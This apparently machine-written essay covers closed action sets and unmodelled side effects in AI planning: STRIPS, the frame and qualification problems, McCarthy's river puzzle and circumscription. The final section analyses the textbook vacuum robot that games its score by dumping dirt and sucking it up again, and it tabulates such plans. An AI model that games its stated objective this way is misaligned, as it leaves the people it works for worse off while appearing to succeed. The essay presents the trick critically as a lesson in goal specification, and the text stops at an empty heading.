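# Closed action sets and unmodelled side effects: can designers list everything a planning agent might do?

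## What a planning agent's list of actions is, and what it can leave out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out a course of action before an agent carries it out. The agent may be a robot, a piece of software or a character in a puzzle. A planning program, or planner, searches through a model that describes the starting situation, the actions the agent can take, and what each action changes. In classical planning, a human designer writes this model by hand.

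An agent's action set is the list of actions in the model. The set is closed if the planner treats any action missing from it as impossible. A closed action set does little harm in a puzzle. In a house or on a computer network, however, the designer has to guess in advance everything the agent might do and every consequence somebody might care about. Probably nobody can do this, and if nobody can, goals need to allow for what the designer leaves out.

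### States, actions and goals

*Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, gives the standard definition of a planning domain as a triple Σ = (S, A, γ). S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, and γ is the transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the resulting state. γ is partial, meaning that it has no value for some pairs, because some actions can't be performed in some states. For example, a robot cannot pick up a cup in another room. A planning problem adds a start state s₀ and a set of goal states S_g. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and it solves the problem if applying the actions in order from s₀ leads to a state in S_g.

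A model can rule out an action in two ways. The designer can include the action in A but leave γ undefined for it in certain states, which records a judgement about that action. The action can also be missing from A, which doesn't record why. The agent may be unable to do it, or the designer may have thought it irrelevant or never thought of it. The search runs the same way whatever the reason.

A designer could write γ out as a table. The textbook chapter *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* starts to do this for a robot that delivers coffee and mail among four locations. Besides the robot's location, the model tracks four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot has coffee and whether a man called Sam wants some. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. Adding one more fact, such as the robot's battery level, means changing every state in the table. Designers therefore describe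 an action by the facts it changes. A fact that can change, such as "the robot has coffee", is called a fluent.

The most influential notation of this kind comes from a planner called STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). Nilsson and Fikes described it in *STRIPS* (1970) while they were still building it for the institute's robot research. A STRIPS action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it; an add list of facts that become true; and a delete list of facts that the planner must remove.

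Take a household robot that does laundry. A dirty red shirt is in the drum of the washing machine, along with some white sheets. The designer has written one of the robot's actions like this:

```
run-hot-wash
  preconditions:  shirt in drum, door closed, hot water in tank
  add list:       shirt clean
  delete list:    shirt dirty, hot water in tank
```

Suppose the start state is {shirt dirty, shirt in drum, sheets in drum, sheets white, door closed, hot water in tank} and the goal is {shirt clean}. To predict the result, the planner removes the delete list from the state and then puts in the add list:

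γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is {shirt clean, shirt in drum, sheets in drum, sheets white, door closed}. It contains the goal, so the one-step plan ⟨run-hot-wash⟩ is a solution. It also contains "sheets white", although the designer wrote nothing about what a hot wash does to sheets.

### Why silence means "unchanged"

That last prediction follows from the STRIPS convention of naming only the facts that an action affects and treating all others as unchanged. Nilsson and Fikes adopted it to avoid a practical problem with Cordell Green's earlier planner, which used ordinary logic throughout. They explained that Green's approach needed a special axiom for everything an action did not affect. If the robot moved, a separate statement had to establish that a box elsewhere in the room stayed where it was, and the program might have to prove this again after every move.

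In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called this the "STRIPS assumption". They acknowledged that it began as an ad hoc device, adopted out of frustration with the logic, and that nobody gave it a satisfactory formal meaning for years. It was nonetheless the basis of most planning research for a long time.

The assumption that an action changes only what its description lists is appealing largely because most actions do leave most things alone. But if a designer leaves out an effect, the model makes a definite prediction that the effect won't happen. For example, the coffee robot's model includes a rule that once the robot has coffee, it keeps the coffee unless it delivers it. As the textbook chapter points out, this rule implies that the robot cannot drop, drink or lose the coffee, and that nobody can steal it. It seems unlikely that a designer would deliberately assert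 any of those things about a real robot.

### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

Researchers who tried to describe actions in logic ran into three related difficulties.

The frame problem concerns the effects of actions. It is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every non-effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a designer who lists them all needs almost M × N axioms for M actions and N properties.

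The qualification problem is about preconditions. In the words of McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, a full statement of the conditions for an action to succeed would need an "impractical and implausible number of qualifications". The hot wash also needs electricity, an open tap, an unkinked hose and a clear drain, and anyone can add to that list. (McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for conjecturing that the obstacles one can derive from the known facts are the only ones.)

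The ramification problem is how to describe an action's indirect effects, so it too belongs with effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of walking into a room, which also brings your shirt into the room. It also describes a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are open. The action set contains "open the left lock" and "open the right lock" but not "open the suitcase", yet an agent can open the suitcase by opening both locks.

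Of these, researchers consider only the frame problem more or less solved, at least in its technical form. Modern logics let a designer state once, as a default, that nothing changes without a reason, and then add exceptions without rewriting the rest. The encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem uses the rule that moving an object does not change its colour, which fails when someone moves the object into a pot of paint. A designer who remembers the paint pot can now easily add it as an exception, but the prediction will still be wrong if the designer doesn't think of it.

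Action models can also leave out what happens when an action's preconditions fail, a gap that gets less attention. Some standard treatments specify only that the action's usual effects are then not guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI objects that this treats different cases alike: you cannot attempt to board a plane in London while you are in Sydney, but you can attempt to withdraw money you do not have, and the attempt will go wrong. Failed attempts can have effects of their own, as when a washing machine with a blocked drain floods the kitchen.

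### Three gaps, and a deeper one

The laundry robot can go wrong through three different omissions, and they call for different repairs.

Suppose first that the washing machine breaks down. The robot has arms and there is a basin, so it could wash the shirt by hand, but hand-washing is a missing action because the designer never listed it. The planner searches the action set, finds nothing that makes the shirt clean, and reports that no plan exists. When a planner has a closed action set, "no plan" means only that no combination of the listed actions reaches the goal.

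Now suppose the machine works, but the red dye runs and the sheets come out pink. The hot wash is on the list of actions, and the model has a fluent for whether the sheets are white, but nobody put "sheets white" on the hot wash's delete list. This is a missing effect. A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of the stated goal. The pink sheets are an unmodelled side effect, because a planner using this description could not have predicted them.

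The wash also empties the hot-water tank, and someone takes a cold shower. This time the action's description models the effect correctly. "Hot water in tank" is on the delete list, and the planner computed that it would become false. The stated goal, {shirt clean}, doesn't mention hot water, so the plan still counted as a complete success. The goal is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something its author cares about.

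It is easy to confuse the sheets with the shower, since both are unwelcome results of the same wash. One way to tell them apart is to add the neglected fact to the goal and run the planner again:

- With the goal {shirt clean, hot water in tank}, the plan changes. If the action set includes heating the tank, the planner puts that at the end; if it includes a cold wash, the planner may use that.
- With the goal {shirt clean, sheets white}, the plan stays exactly as it was, because according to the model the hot wash keeps the sheets white. The designer has written a better goal and will get pink sheets anyway.

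The form of the goal matters too. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* distinguishes achievement goals, such as {shirt clean}, which have to hold in the final state, from maintenance goals, which have to hold in every state the agent passes through and which designers often use for safety. Reheating the tank after a hot wash satisfies the achievement goal "hot water in tank", but it doesn't help the person who was in the shower during the wash. Only a maintenance goal would have ruled out the hot wash.

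The error caused by a missing effect recurs whenever the circumstances do, and the search can favour plans that produce it. If washing everything together takes one load and separating the colours takes two, a planner that minimises the number of actions will choose the mixed load every time, because its model leaves out the risk that the colours will run. Nau grants that most real environments break the assumptions of classical planning, and considers the resulting errors acceptable if they are infrequent and without severe consequences. That seems right for a gripper that occasionally slips, but a missing effect can cause errors frequently.

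A more fundamental problem is that the model may lack the fluent needed to describe an effect. Suppose the shirt shrinks, and the model has no fluent for whether the shirt fits. The designer can't fix this by adding an entry to a delete list, as in the case of the sheets, because there is no fluent to add. For the same reason, no action description can include the shirt's size, no goal can protect it, and no check on the robot's progress can test for it. A missing fluent can also hide a precondition. If the model has no fluent for whether the tap behind the machine is open, the same action in what looks like the same state can work on Monday and fail on Tuesday, and nothing in the model will explain the difference.

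In practice, the fluents are a small finite set of features that somebody considered important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI says there seems to be no systematic account in the AI literature of how to choose them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated the difficulty with an invented property. He called any particle a "fridgeon" at a given moment if his fridge is switched on at that moment, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logic can represent this property, as the encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem notes. But the example shows that "most things stay the same" is true only relative to a vocabulary, which somebody has to choose before the planner starts.

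### The designer's model, the agent's model and the world

So far, "the model" has meant both the designer's picture of the household and the agent's model, which can differ. Most of the designer's picture is never written down. The agent's model is the set of descriptions the designer supplied. The world is the house itself.

If the designer knows that red dye runs but didn't think to include it, only the agent's model is wrong, and asking the designer what happens to the sheets would reveal the error. If the designer has never done laundry, asking won't help, because the designer's model has the same error. Finding it takes a ruined wash or someone else's experience.

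Many differences between the designer's model and the agent's are deliberate. Nau describes a service robot whose action for going from a room to a hallway omits the door between them. The designer knows about the door and leaves it to a lower level of the system. Planning is feasible only if the model omits some details of this sort, so the designer needs a way to tell which omissions are safe.

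Checking the model against the world during execution is of limited help. STRIPS produced plans for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson recalled that when Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the world model, the robot's effectors, or both. They built a monitor that, for each step of a plan, worked backwards from the goal and the preconditions of later actions to find the facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. It tested only those facts, since the world rarely matches the expected state exactly and the plan doesn't need it to.

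This design is sensible for getting boxes into the right rooms, but the monitor detects only surprises that interfere with the plan. If the laundry robot's next step is to take the shirt out of the drum, the monitor checks that the shirt is clean and in the drum. It would not detect that the sheets had turned pink, even if a camera were pointed at them.

### What an agent can issue and what it can do

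The actions in a plan are usually more abstract than the commands a robot's hardware executes. Nilsson and Fikes separate the operator, which the planner applies to a model, from the routine, the program that makes the robot move. Nau breaks "open door" down into identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it, pulling, and letting go. Primitive actions, such as "close gripper" or "turn left wheel", are the lowest-level commands the agent can issue.

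The manufacturer can easily list every command the robot's hardware accepts, and the robot can issue no others. But ten commands yield 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty steps, and the effect of a sequence depends on where the robot is. "Open gripper" puts a mug down if there is a table underneath, but over a stairwell the same command drops it two floors, even though "drop the mug down the stairwell" is not on the list.

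If a planner can choose only from a list of household tasks, and dropping a mug isn't on the list, it will never plan to drop one, though the robot may still do so by running its put-down routine in the wrong place. A planner that searches over primitive commands can plan to drop a mug if its model covers falling mugs and dropping one would help achieve the goal. Closing the task list therefore limits which plans the search can return, while the robot's hardware and surroundings limit what it can cause.

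## Crossing the river: the bridge and the helicopter nobody mentioned

Puzzles seldom list the permitted actions, yet most people solve them as if they did. The computer scientist John McCarthy examined this habit in his 1980 paper on circumscription, using a puzzle that was already a standard exercise in AI. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river, where there is a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals will eat the missionaries. How can all six cross?

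### The puzzle as a search problem

Saul Amarel had proposed a compact way to represent the puzzle for a computer. A state is a triple (m, c, b), giving the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The start is 331 and the goal is 000. Since m and c run from 0 to 3 and b is 0 or 1, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. McCarthy's note *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972) gives the safety condition as:

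(m = 0 or m ≥ c) and (m = 3 or m ≤ c)

The first half of the condition protects the missionaries on the starting bank, and the second half protects those on the far bank. Together they remove 12 of the 32 combinations.

The action set has five members, one for each boatload: one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals, or one of each. Rowing away subtracts the load from the starting bank and rowing back adds it. At the start, sending one or two missionaries leaves the rest outnumbered. Sending one cannibal is safe but pointless, because that cannibal has to row the boat back. That leaves two useful opening moves, to 310 or to 220. One full solution takes eleven crossings:

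331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, calls programming this search an elementary student exercise. That did not satisfy him because, as the 1972 note had already explained, Amarel's triples are "not the problem but the solution" in terms of what a solver has to know. Whoever chose the triples had already decided that rowing was the only possible action.

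The designer has also decided what rowing does. To get the number of missionaries on the far bank, the program computes 3 − m. McCarthy points out that this relies on a law of conservation of missionaries, which assumes that nobody falls in or wanders off. The triples also don't record whether anyone is alive, so the program can't predict a death as the effect of an action. It avoids a massacre because the designer has forbidden certain states.

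### What the text leaves open

McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. You object that no bridge is mentioned. The solver answers, correctly, that nothing in the puzzle rules one out. In logic, a conclusion follows from some statements only if it is true in every situation where the statements are true. Every sentence of the puzzle is true of a river with the six travellers, the two-seat rowboat and a bridge upstream, but "the boat is the only way across" is false there, so it does not follow from the puzzle. Adding ordinary knowledge about rivers doesn't help, because ordinary rivers often have bridges.

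If you reword the puzzle to exclude bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and after that a winged horse, or having the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two people row. The last proposal differs from the others because it uses only things that the puzzle mentions, so excluding every other vehicle and structure would not rule it out.

When the puzzler gives up and reveals the answer, the solver objects to that too, saying that the boat might leak or lack oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it. These objections concern the preconditions of rowing, so they are cases of the qualification problem. The puzzler therefore has to close two lists, one of the ways to cross and one of the things that could stop the boat.

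McCarthy calls it cheating to add to the puzzle that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat. People solve the puzzle without being told this, and he suspects that the only wording without loopholes would amount to Amarel's representation written out in English. The program would then be given the state space, which McCarthy wanted it to derive from the story.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the program is for. Someone who just wants to get six people across a particular river has no reason to object to the extra sentence. In a later paper, McCarthy conceded that it isn't clear what counts as cheating on a single problem, where the extreme case is a program that merely prints the answer. He proposed to settle the matter by requiring one program to solve many variants of the puzzle.

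### Circumscription, step by step

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from a set of statements also follows from any larger set containing them. A reader who has concluded that there is no bridge will drop that conclusion on hearing of one, so the reader's reasoning is nonmonotonic.

Circumscription adds this ability to ordinary logic. It works for any property, not just for being an obstacle: the reasoner conjectures that the only things with the property are the ones that must have it, given the facts. Let A(P) be a sentence that states the facts about a property P, and let A(Φ) be the same sentence with another property Φ in place of P. The circumscription of P in A is:

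A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

Here ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". Φ is a blank, which the reasoner may fill with any property that the language can express. The formula has three parts:

1. A(Φ) supposes that Φ meets every condition that the facts impose on P.
2. ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) supposes that everything with Φ also has P, so Φ is no broader than P.
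3. ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)) is the conclusion. Everything with P also has Φ, so the two properties coincide.

In other words, if a narrow property is enough to satisfy the facts, P is no broader than that.

McCarthy works through an example with toy blocks, and the same steps apply to the river. Let W(x) mean "x is a way of crossing", and suppose that the facts about W are just W(boat). Then the circumscription of W is:

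Φ(boat) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → W(x)) → ∀x (W(x) → Φ(x))

Fill the blank with "x = boat". The first part becomes "boat = boat", which is true. The second becomes "if x is the boat, x is a way of crossing", which is the fact we started with. Both suppositions hold, so we get the conclusion:

∀x (W(x) → x = boat)

The boat is the only way across. This excludes the bridge, the helicopter and the winged horse, although nobody had to think of them.

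Now someone mentions a bridge. The facts become W(boat) ∧ W(bridge), and the reasoner has to circumscribe again from the new facts:

Φ(boat) ∧ Φ(bridge) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → W(x)) → ∀x (W(x) → Φ(x))

If we fill the blank with "x = boat" as before, Φ(bridge) becomes "bridge = boat". That is false, so the first supposition fails and the old conclusion no longer follows. Filling it with "x = boat or x = bridge" does work, and gives:

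∀x (W(x) → x = boat ∨ x = bridge)

The program now concludes that the boat and the bridge are the only ways across, which still rules out a helicopter. It has to discard its earlier conclusion that the boat was the only way, because keeping both would imply that the bridge is the boat.

The rule can also exclude possibilities that a reader would leave open. McCarthy shows that applying circumscription to "A is a block or B is a block" gives the conclusion that either A is the only block or B is. By the same reasoning, if a story includes the statement that the travellers have a boat or a raft, the program will infer that they don't have both.

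### Two lists, and what to minimise

The same rule deals with leaks and sea monsters. The designer states that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the program then circumscribes "prevents". If no obstacle follows from the facts, the program conjectures that there is none. This also answers the worry that circumscription would rule out the oars along with the bridge, because the program minimises obstacles and a lack of oars is an obstacle. This approach requires a language in which "something wrong with the boat" counts as a thing, which McCarthy expected some philosophers and scientists to resist.

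Minimising ways of crossing leads a planner to the pessimistic conjecture that it has no options beyond those it was given, while minimising obstacles leads it to the optimistic conjecture that nothing is wrong with the boat. If the first is wrong, the travellers spend an afternoon rowing when they could have walked, but if the second is wrong, people may drown. Circumscription treats the two conjectures alike because its schema doesn't represent how harmful each mistake would be.

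McCarthy also suggests using circumscription to conclude that, when a block moves, everything else stays where it was unless one can prove that it moved. This also closes the list of effects, so a laundry robot that reasoned this way would still predict white sheets.

The designer still has to choose what to minimise. McCarthy acknowledges that the results depend on which predicates express the facts, so two accurate descriptions of the same scene can lead to different conjectures. In the example above, W applied to objects, so circumscribing it leaves only the boat but doesn't rule out four people hanging on to the outside. W would have to apply to ways of using the boat to rule that out. McCarthy adds that a program would need subject-specific rules of thumb for deciding which circumscriptions to make and when to take them back. In 2003 he still considered it an open question what to circumscribe.

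### Writing the closure down as an axiom

The plain alternative is to state in ordinary logic that the listed actions are all there are. Researchers often do this in the situation calculus, a logical language in which do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *KR & R*, define it as a language for worlds where "all changes are the result of named actions". A domain closure axiom goes further and says which actions there are. If row(m, c) means rowing m missionaries and c cannibals across, the axiom for the puzzle is:

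∀a (a = row(1,0) ∨ a = row(2,0) ∨ a = row(0,1) ∨ a = row(0,2) ∨ a = row(1,1))

Further axioms, called unique names axioms, state that these are five different actions. Both kinds of axiom are still in use, and *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) and *Decidable Reasoning About Time in Finite-Domain Situation Calculus Theories* (2024) each include them among the basic components of a theory.

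A closure axiom helps prove that a problem has no solution, as is the case for the puzzle with four missionaries and four cannibals. McCarthy describes the form such a proof would take. It identifies a condition φ that is true at the start and never true at the goal, and shows that every action taken while φ holds leads either to disaster or to another situation where φ holds. The travellers therefore can't reach the goal safely. The proof has to cover every action, and without a closure axiom those might include walking over a bridge. The axiom limits them to five kinds of crossing.

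The closure axiom causes a problem if the designer later adds the action "walk over the bridge" and states that it differs from all five kinds of rowing. The theory then contradicts itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. To fix this, the designer has to find the axiom, delete it and write a longer one. With circumscription, the designer adds a fact and the program works out the closure again.

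Circumscription has drawbacks. Its conclusions are conjectures, and a person or program has to find a suitable Φ each time. McCarthy noted that most theorem-proving programs of the day handled such schemas badly. They usually needed human help even with mathematical induction, where the schema is fixed.

Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, defends plain axioms of a related kind. An explanation closure axiom lists everything that could have caused a change. If a wall has changed colour, somebody painted or wallpapered it. An action closure axiom lists the relevant actions that occurred during some period. Critics complained that such axioms fail in a richer world, where people can also spray, tile or panel a wall. Schubert grants this, but replies that axioms about effects fail in the same way and researchers rely on them anyway. For example,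 having paint and a brush is not enough to paint a wall if the paint has dried out. The reply is fair, but it gives no reason to trust either list.

Schubert also argues that closure requires only practical certainty. Someone in a room often has good reason to believe they know every relevant thing anybody did there in the last ten minutes. A designer can restrict an action closure axiom to particular places, times, agents and kinds of action. Schubert argues that nonmonotonic logics generally make a much stronger assumption of completeness, which covers everything at once and can lead to bizarre conclusions in large examples.

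### Inference in puzzles, conjecture in life

McCarthy thought the status of the closed list depends on the setting. By convention, a puzzle contains only what it mentions and what follows from that together with common sense. Circumscription then works like a rule of inference, and the solver is justified in accepting the result. If six real people on a river bank brought you the same problem, you would treat the result as a hypothesis. The 1972 note makes the same contrast: someone advising real missionaries would probably ask whether there was a bridge, whereas someone reading a puzzle would think the question went against its spirit.

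The claim about puzzles depends heavily on which facts go into A. McCarthy's convention draws on "a certain part of common sense knowledge", and common sense includes the fact that many people can swim. If that fact is in A, swimming follows as a way of crossing, and circumscription won't remove it. Human readers exclude swimming anyway. A designer can get the same result by leaving swimming out of A, but this means choosing the facts with the intended answer in mind, which is close to what McCarthy called cheating.

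By 2003 he was using the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied what listeners can infer by assuming that a speaker isn't trying to mislead them, to explain these exclusions. If there were a bridge, the puzzler should have mentioned it. This explanation seems closer to what readers do. It also makes the inference depend on the puzzler's behaviour, which the facts in A don't describe.

An example from Schubert supports this reading. In a standard test story, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey. If we add the sentence "Between loading and firing, another action either did or did not take place", readers begin to doubt that the gun was still loaded, even though the sentence is true whatever happened and so carries no information. "There either is or isn't a bridge" would have a similar effect on someone reading the river puzzle. Circumscription gives the same answer with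 or without such a sentence, because a sentence that is always true adds no condition on Φ. Schubert concludes that we treat a story as closed because we expect the narrator to report everything relevant.

He also finds a case outside stories where the list of actions can be closed. Someone planning to repaint a wall doesn't intend to let other people interfere, and can arrange to be alone in the room. The closed list is then much firmer than a conjecture, even though the situation is real. So whether someone can guarantee the list seems to matter more than whether the problem comes from a puzzle or from life. A puzzler can guarantee it by stipulation, and a person in sole control of a room can often guarantee it for what happens there.

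However, the painter's guarantee covers only which actions will take place, not their effects. Schubert himself imagines that the wall he painted blue turns green as it dries, and says he would then revise his effect axioms. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a better way to change the wall's colour.

### Why not give the bridge a probability?

Some of McCarthy's contemporaries proposed to avoid all this by treating the bridge as possible but improbable. The first of McCarthy's two replies is that a situation involving cannibals with these peculiar habits has no probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. This is not very convincing, because people make reasonable bets about the details of far-fetched stories, and a bridge is a familiar object even in a story about cannibals.

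McCarthy's second reply is better. A probability calculation starts from a sample space, the set of possibilities over which probability is distributed. People reading the puzzle settle on the normal interpretation before bridges or sea monsters occur to them, so they never construct a sample space that includes these. Something has to produce the normal interpretation first, and McCarthy thinks this takes nonmonotonic reasoning. The underlying difficulty is unawareness, because a solver who hasn't thought of a bridge hasn't assigned it any probability, even a low one.

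One could answer that the sample space can include an entry for "some other way across" without saying what it is. McCarthy can't easily reject this, since he wants a language that can express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". If a program can reason about an unnamed obstacle, it can presumably give one a probability. But a planner couldn't learn from such an entry where to look for the other way across or how to use it. At most, the planner could infer that looking is worthwhile.

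Probabilities are useful for risks that the designer does know about, and one of McCarthy's own variants of the puzzle includes such a risk. In this variant, a cannibal who is alone in the boat steals it with probability 1/10. A cannibal rows back alone four times in the eleven-crossing solution above, so if each occasion is an independent risk, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. (McCarthy says that one should infer 0.9, which would fit a single risk for the whole trip.) If a missionary rows back on the first and last return trips instead, the plan still takes eleven crossings, but a cannibal is alone in the boat only twice, so the probability rises to 0.81. A planner whose model includes the risk of theft can find this better plan, but a planner whose model omits it will rate the two plans equally.

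### Adding the bridge afterwards

McCarthy's later work on the puzzle concerns how hard it is to correct a model once someone has pointed out an omission. He calls a representation elaboration tolerant to the extent that a designer can modify it for new circumstances without starting again. The best modification simply adds sentences. The worst is what he calls "brain surgery", where the designer has to know the exact form of an existing formula and alter it. For example, one variant makes Jesus one of the missionaries, and readers infer that he can walk across. A designer can allow for this by changing the formula that limits the boat to two people so that it doesn't count Jesus. This gives the right answer, but only someone who already knows how the model works can do it.

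*Elaboration Tolerance* lists twenty variants. Nineteen are from the original version, and one, added in 2003, makes anyone who has rowed twice too tired to row again. Some variants introduce a new action, some add a precondition or an effect, and some only change a number. Amarel's triples accommodate very few of them, because the representation fixes the set of states in advance and has no place for an oar or an island. A sentence or two of English is enough for people to understand any of them and mostly agree on what would solve it, though they can still get the answer wrong. McCarthy originally wrote that with a boat for three, four of each group could cross but five could not, and later added a correction saying that Joohyung Lee had shown that five can.

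McCarthy wanted a logical language as tolerant as English, but wrote that the paper had not achieved this. He didn't know how to write a version in the situation calculus that would accept even most of the variants. The bridge was one of the easy variants because the designer only has to add sentences, as long as no axiom in the theory makes rowing the only action.

Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, made a thorough attempt at the original nineteen. They used a temporal action logic, in which statements refer to explicit points in time, and organised the model like object-oriented software. Boats, banks and groups of people are classes, each with its own rules. A designer can define a more specific class that inherits the old rules and overrides some of them. To make the test fair, they wrote the basic model as if they didn't know which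 changes would follow, and deliberately fixed the boat's capacity at two.

The table gives some of the variants and the lengths of the plans they found. Each length counts the initial state as a step, so the plan for the original puzzle has length 12.

| Variant | What it changes | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| Four missionaries and four cannibals | A number | No solution |
| One oar on each bank | A precondition of rowing | 14 |
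| One missionary is Jesus | A new way of crossing | 6 |
| There is a bridge | A new way of crossing | 5 |
| The boat leaks | An action needed during rowing | 12 |
| The boat may suffer damage on the way | An event that interrupts rowing | 36 |

Gustafsson and Kvarnström expressed all nineteen variants without removing or changing any part of the original domain description, and their program found plans for seventeen. This was considerably more than McCarthy had managed. An earlier system by Vladimir Lifschitz had covered ten.

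Some of the tolerance comes from separating the description of the domain from the description of each problem, which they wrote afresh every time. Changing three missionaries to four therefore only takes a new problem description, whereas McCarthy wanted to make the change by adding a sentence. They also gave each original rule the condition that no later class overrides it. This lets a designer switch off a rule without editing it, but somebody still has to notice which rule to switch off.

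The bridge shows how easy it is to miss such a rule. Adding it to the domain was simple, because a bridge is just a new kind of place with a limited capacity, connected to both banks. But the part of the program that searched for plans had its own rule that someone must be in the boat at every moment between the start and the end of the plan. In the original puzzle, this saved time by excluding pointless plans. With a bridge, it would have excluded plans in which everybody walks, even though the model now included walking over the bridge, so Gustafsson and Kvarnström had to override that rule as well.

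The other two variants, one with four of each group and one with missionaries who cannot row, have no solution, but the program didn't prove this. It must be given a plan length before it starts, so a failed search rules out only plans of that length. The search also treats anything the model leaves open as the planner's choice. This is reasonable for who gets into the boat next, but not for damage to the boat, because the program would then select the case in which no damage occurs.

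## The vacuum cleaner that can dump its dirt

The unlisted action in the river puzzle would have helped, but an unlisted action can also spoil a goal that looked sound. The usual example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which Russell and Norvig (1995) used in their widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* to explain performance measures, the rules for scoring how well an agent does. They suggested that a plausible measure is the amount of dirt the robot cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warned that "you often get what you ask for", because a clever agent would "bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up and score well. They added that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that is harder than weighing the dirt.

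Later editions made the warning more prominent. *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter of the third edition, moves it into the main text and changes the trick. The robot now raises its score by cleaning up the dirt, "dumping it all on the floor", cleaning it up again, and so on. The chapter concludes that a measure should describe what one wants in the environment, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. The fourth edition, *Artificial Intelligence A Modern Approach*, keeps the passage and puts it next to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that the purpose we give a machine had better be the one we really want.

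### A trick the robot cannot perform

The textbook's vacuum world has two squares, A and B, and either may be dirty. The robot perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. None of these actions puts dirt on the floor, so the robot can't dump dirt and suck it up again, which is the behaviour the textbook warns about. *Rational Agents*, a set of University of Minnesota course slides, lists three actions, none of which dumps dirt, and then warns that a robot told to suck up the most dirt would dump it back.

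The 1995 edition uses the suspect measure in its exercises. The robot there has five actions (go forward, turn right, turn left, suck and turn off). It earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up and loses points for time and for not returning home. The measure seems fine here because no action on the list releases dirt or brings it in, so the robot can collect each piece only once.

The book's accompanying code, *The Vacuum World*, describes the same measure as 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, but computes it by counting the pieces inside the robot. The two methods give the same score in any run with the five listed actions, because none of those actions lets dirt leave the robot. If the robot could dump a piece and vacuum it up again, it would earn 200 points under the description but only 100 under the computation.

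The third edition does state its closed list where an argument depends on it. It considers a simple agent that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, and claims that this agent is rational, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected score. The claim assumes that the agent earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, that clean squares stay clean, that the agent perceives its square correctly, and that "the only available actions are Left, Right, and Suck". Without the last assumption, the claim could be false, because a robot that could clean both squares at once would beat the simple agent. AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, a collection of exercises for the book, asks readers to prove the claim. They need the closed list for the same reason as someone proving that four missionaries and four cannibals can't cross the river.

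### Ten steps with and without Dump

We can see the effect of a fourth action in a small version of this world. The robot starts on square A and has ten steps. Each square starts with one unit of dirt, and each Suck picks up one unit. Under the stated goal, the robot earns one point per unit it sucks up. The owner wants a clean floor, which we can score separately as one point per clean square after each step.

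Without Dump, the best stated score is 2, because there are only two units of dirt. A planner that collects them as early as possible returns Suck, Right, Suck and then idles. Idling needs no extra action, since moving into a wall leaves the robot where it is. One square is clean after each of the first two steps and both are clean after each of the remaining eight, so the plan earns 2 + 16 = 18 points for the floor, the most that any plan using these actions can earn.

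The robot now also has a Dump action, which releases one unit onto its square. By alternating Suck and Dump on A, it can suck at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and score 5. Going to B for the second unit replaces one Dump with a move, so 5 is still the maximum.

| Plan | Units sucked up | Points for the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Suck, Right, Suck, then idle | 2 | 18 |
| Alternate Suck and Dump on A, idle at the last step | 5 | 6 |
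| Suck, Right, Suck, then alternate Dump and Suck on B, idle at the last step | 5 | 15 |

The last two plans score equally on the stated goal, so the planner may return either. Among plans that suck up five units, the floor score ranges from 5 to 15. Even the best of these plans leaves the owner worse off than when the robot could not dump its dirt.

The planner's description of Dump is accurate and correctly predicts the dirty floor. The stated goal is underspecified because it doesn't account for the dirty floor, just as the laundry robot's goal didn't account for the hot water. The designer overlooked Dump earlier, when judging the goal by imagining a robot that couldn't dump.

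The same loophole can arise without any new action, so a designer who checked only the names of the actions would miss it. An AIMA exercise describes a faulty robot whose Suck action fails to clean a dirty square a quarter of the time and deposits dirt on a clean square a quarter of the time. If its owner rewarded it for each unit of dirt sucked up, it could stay on one square and suck continuously. On average it would collect 3 units every 16 steps, or about 188 in 1,000 steps.

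### What a longer list does to the two scores

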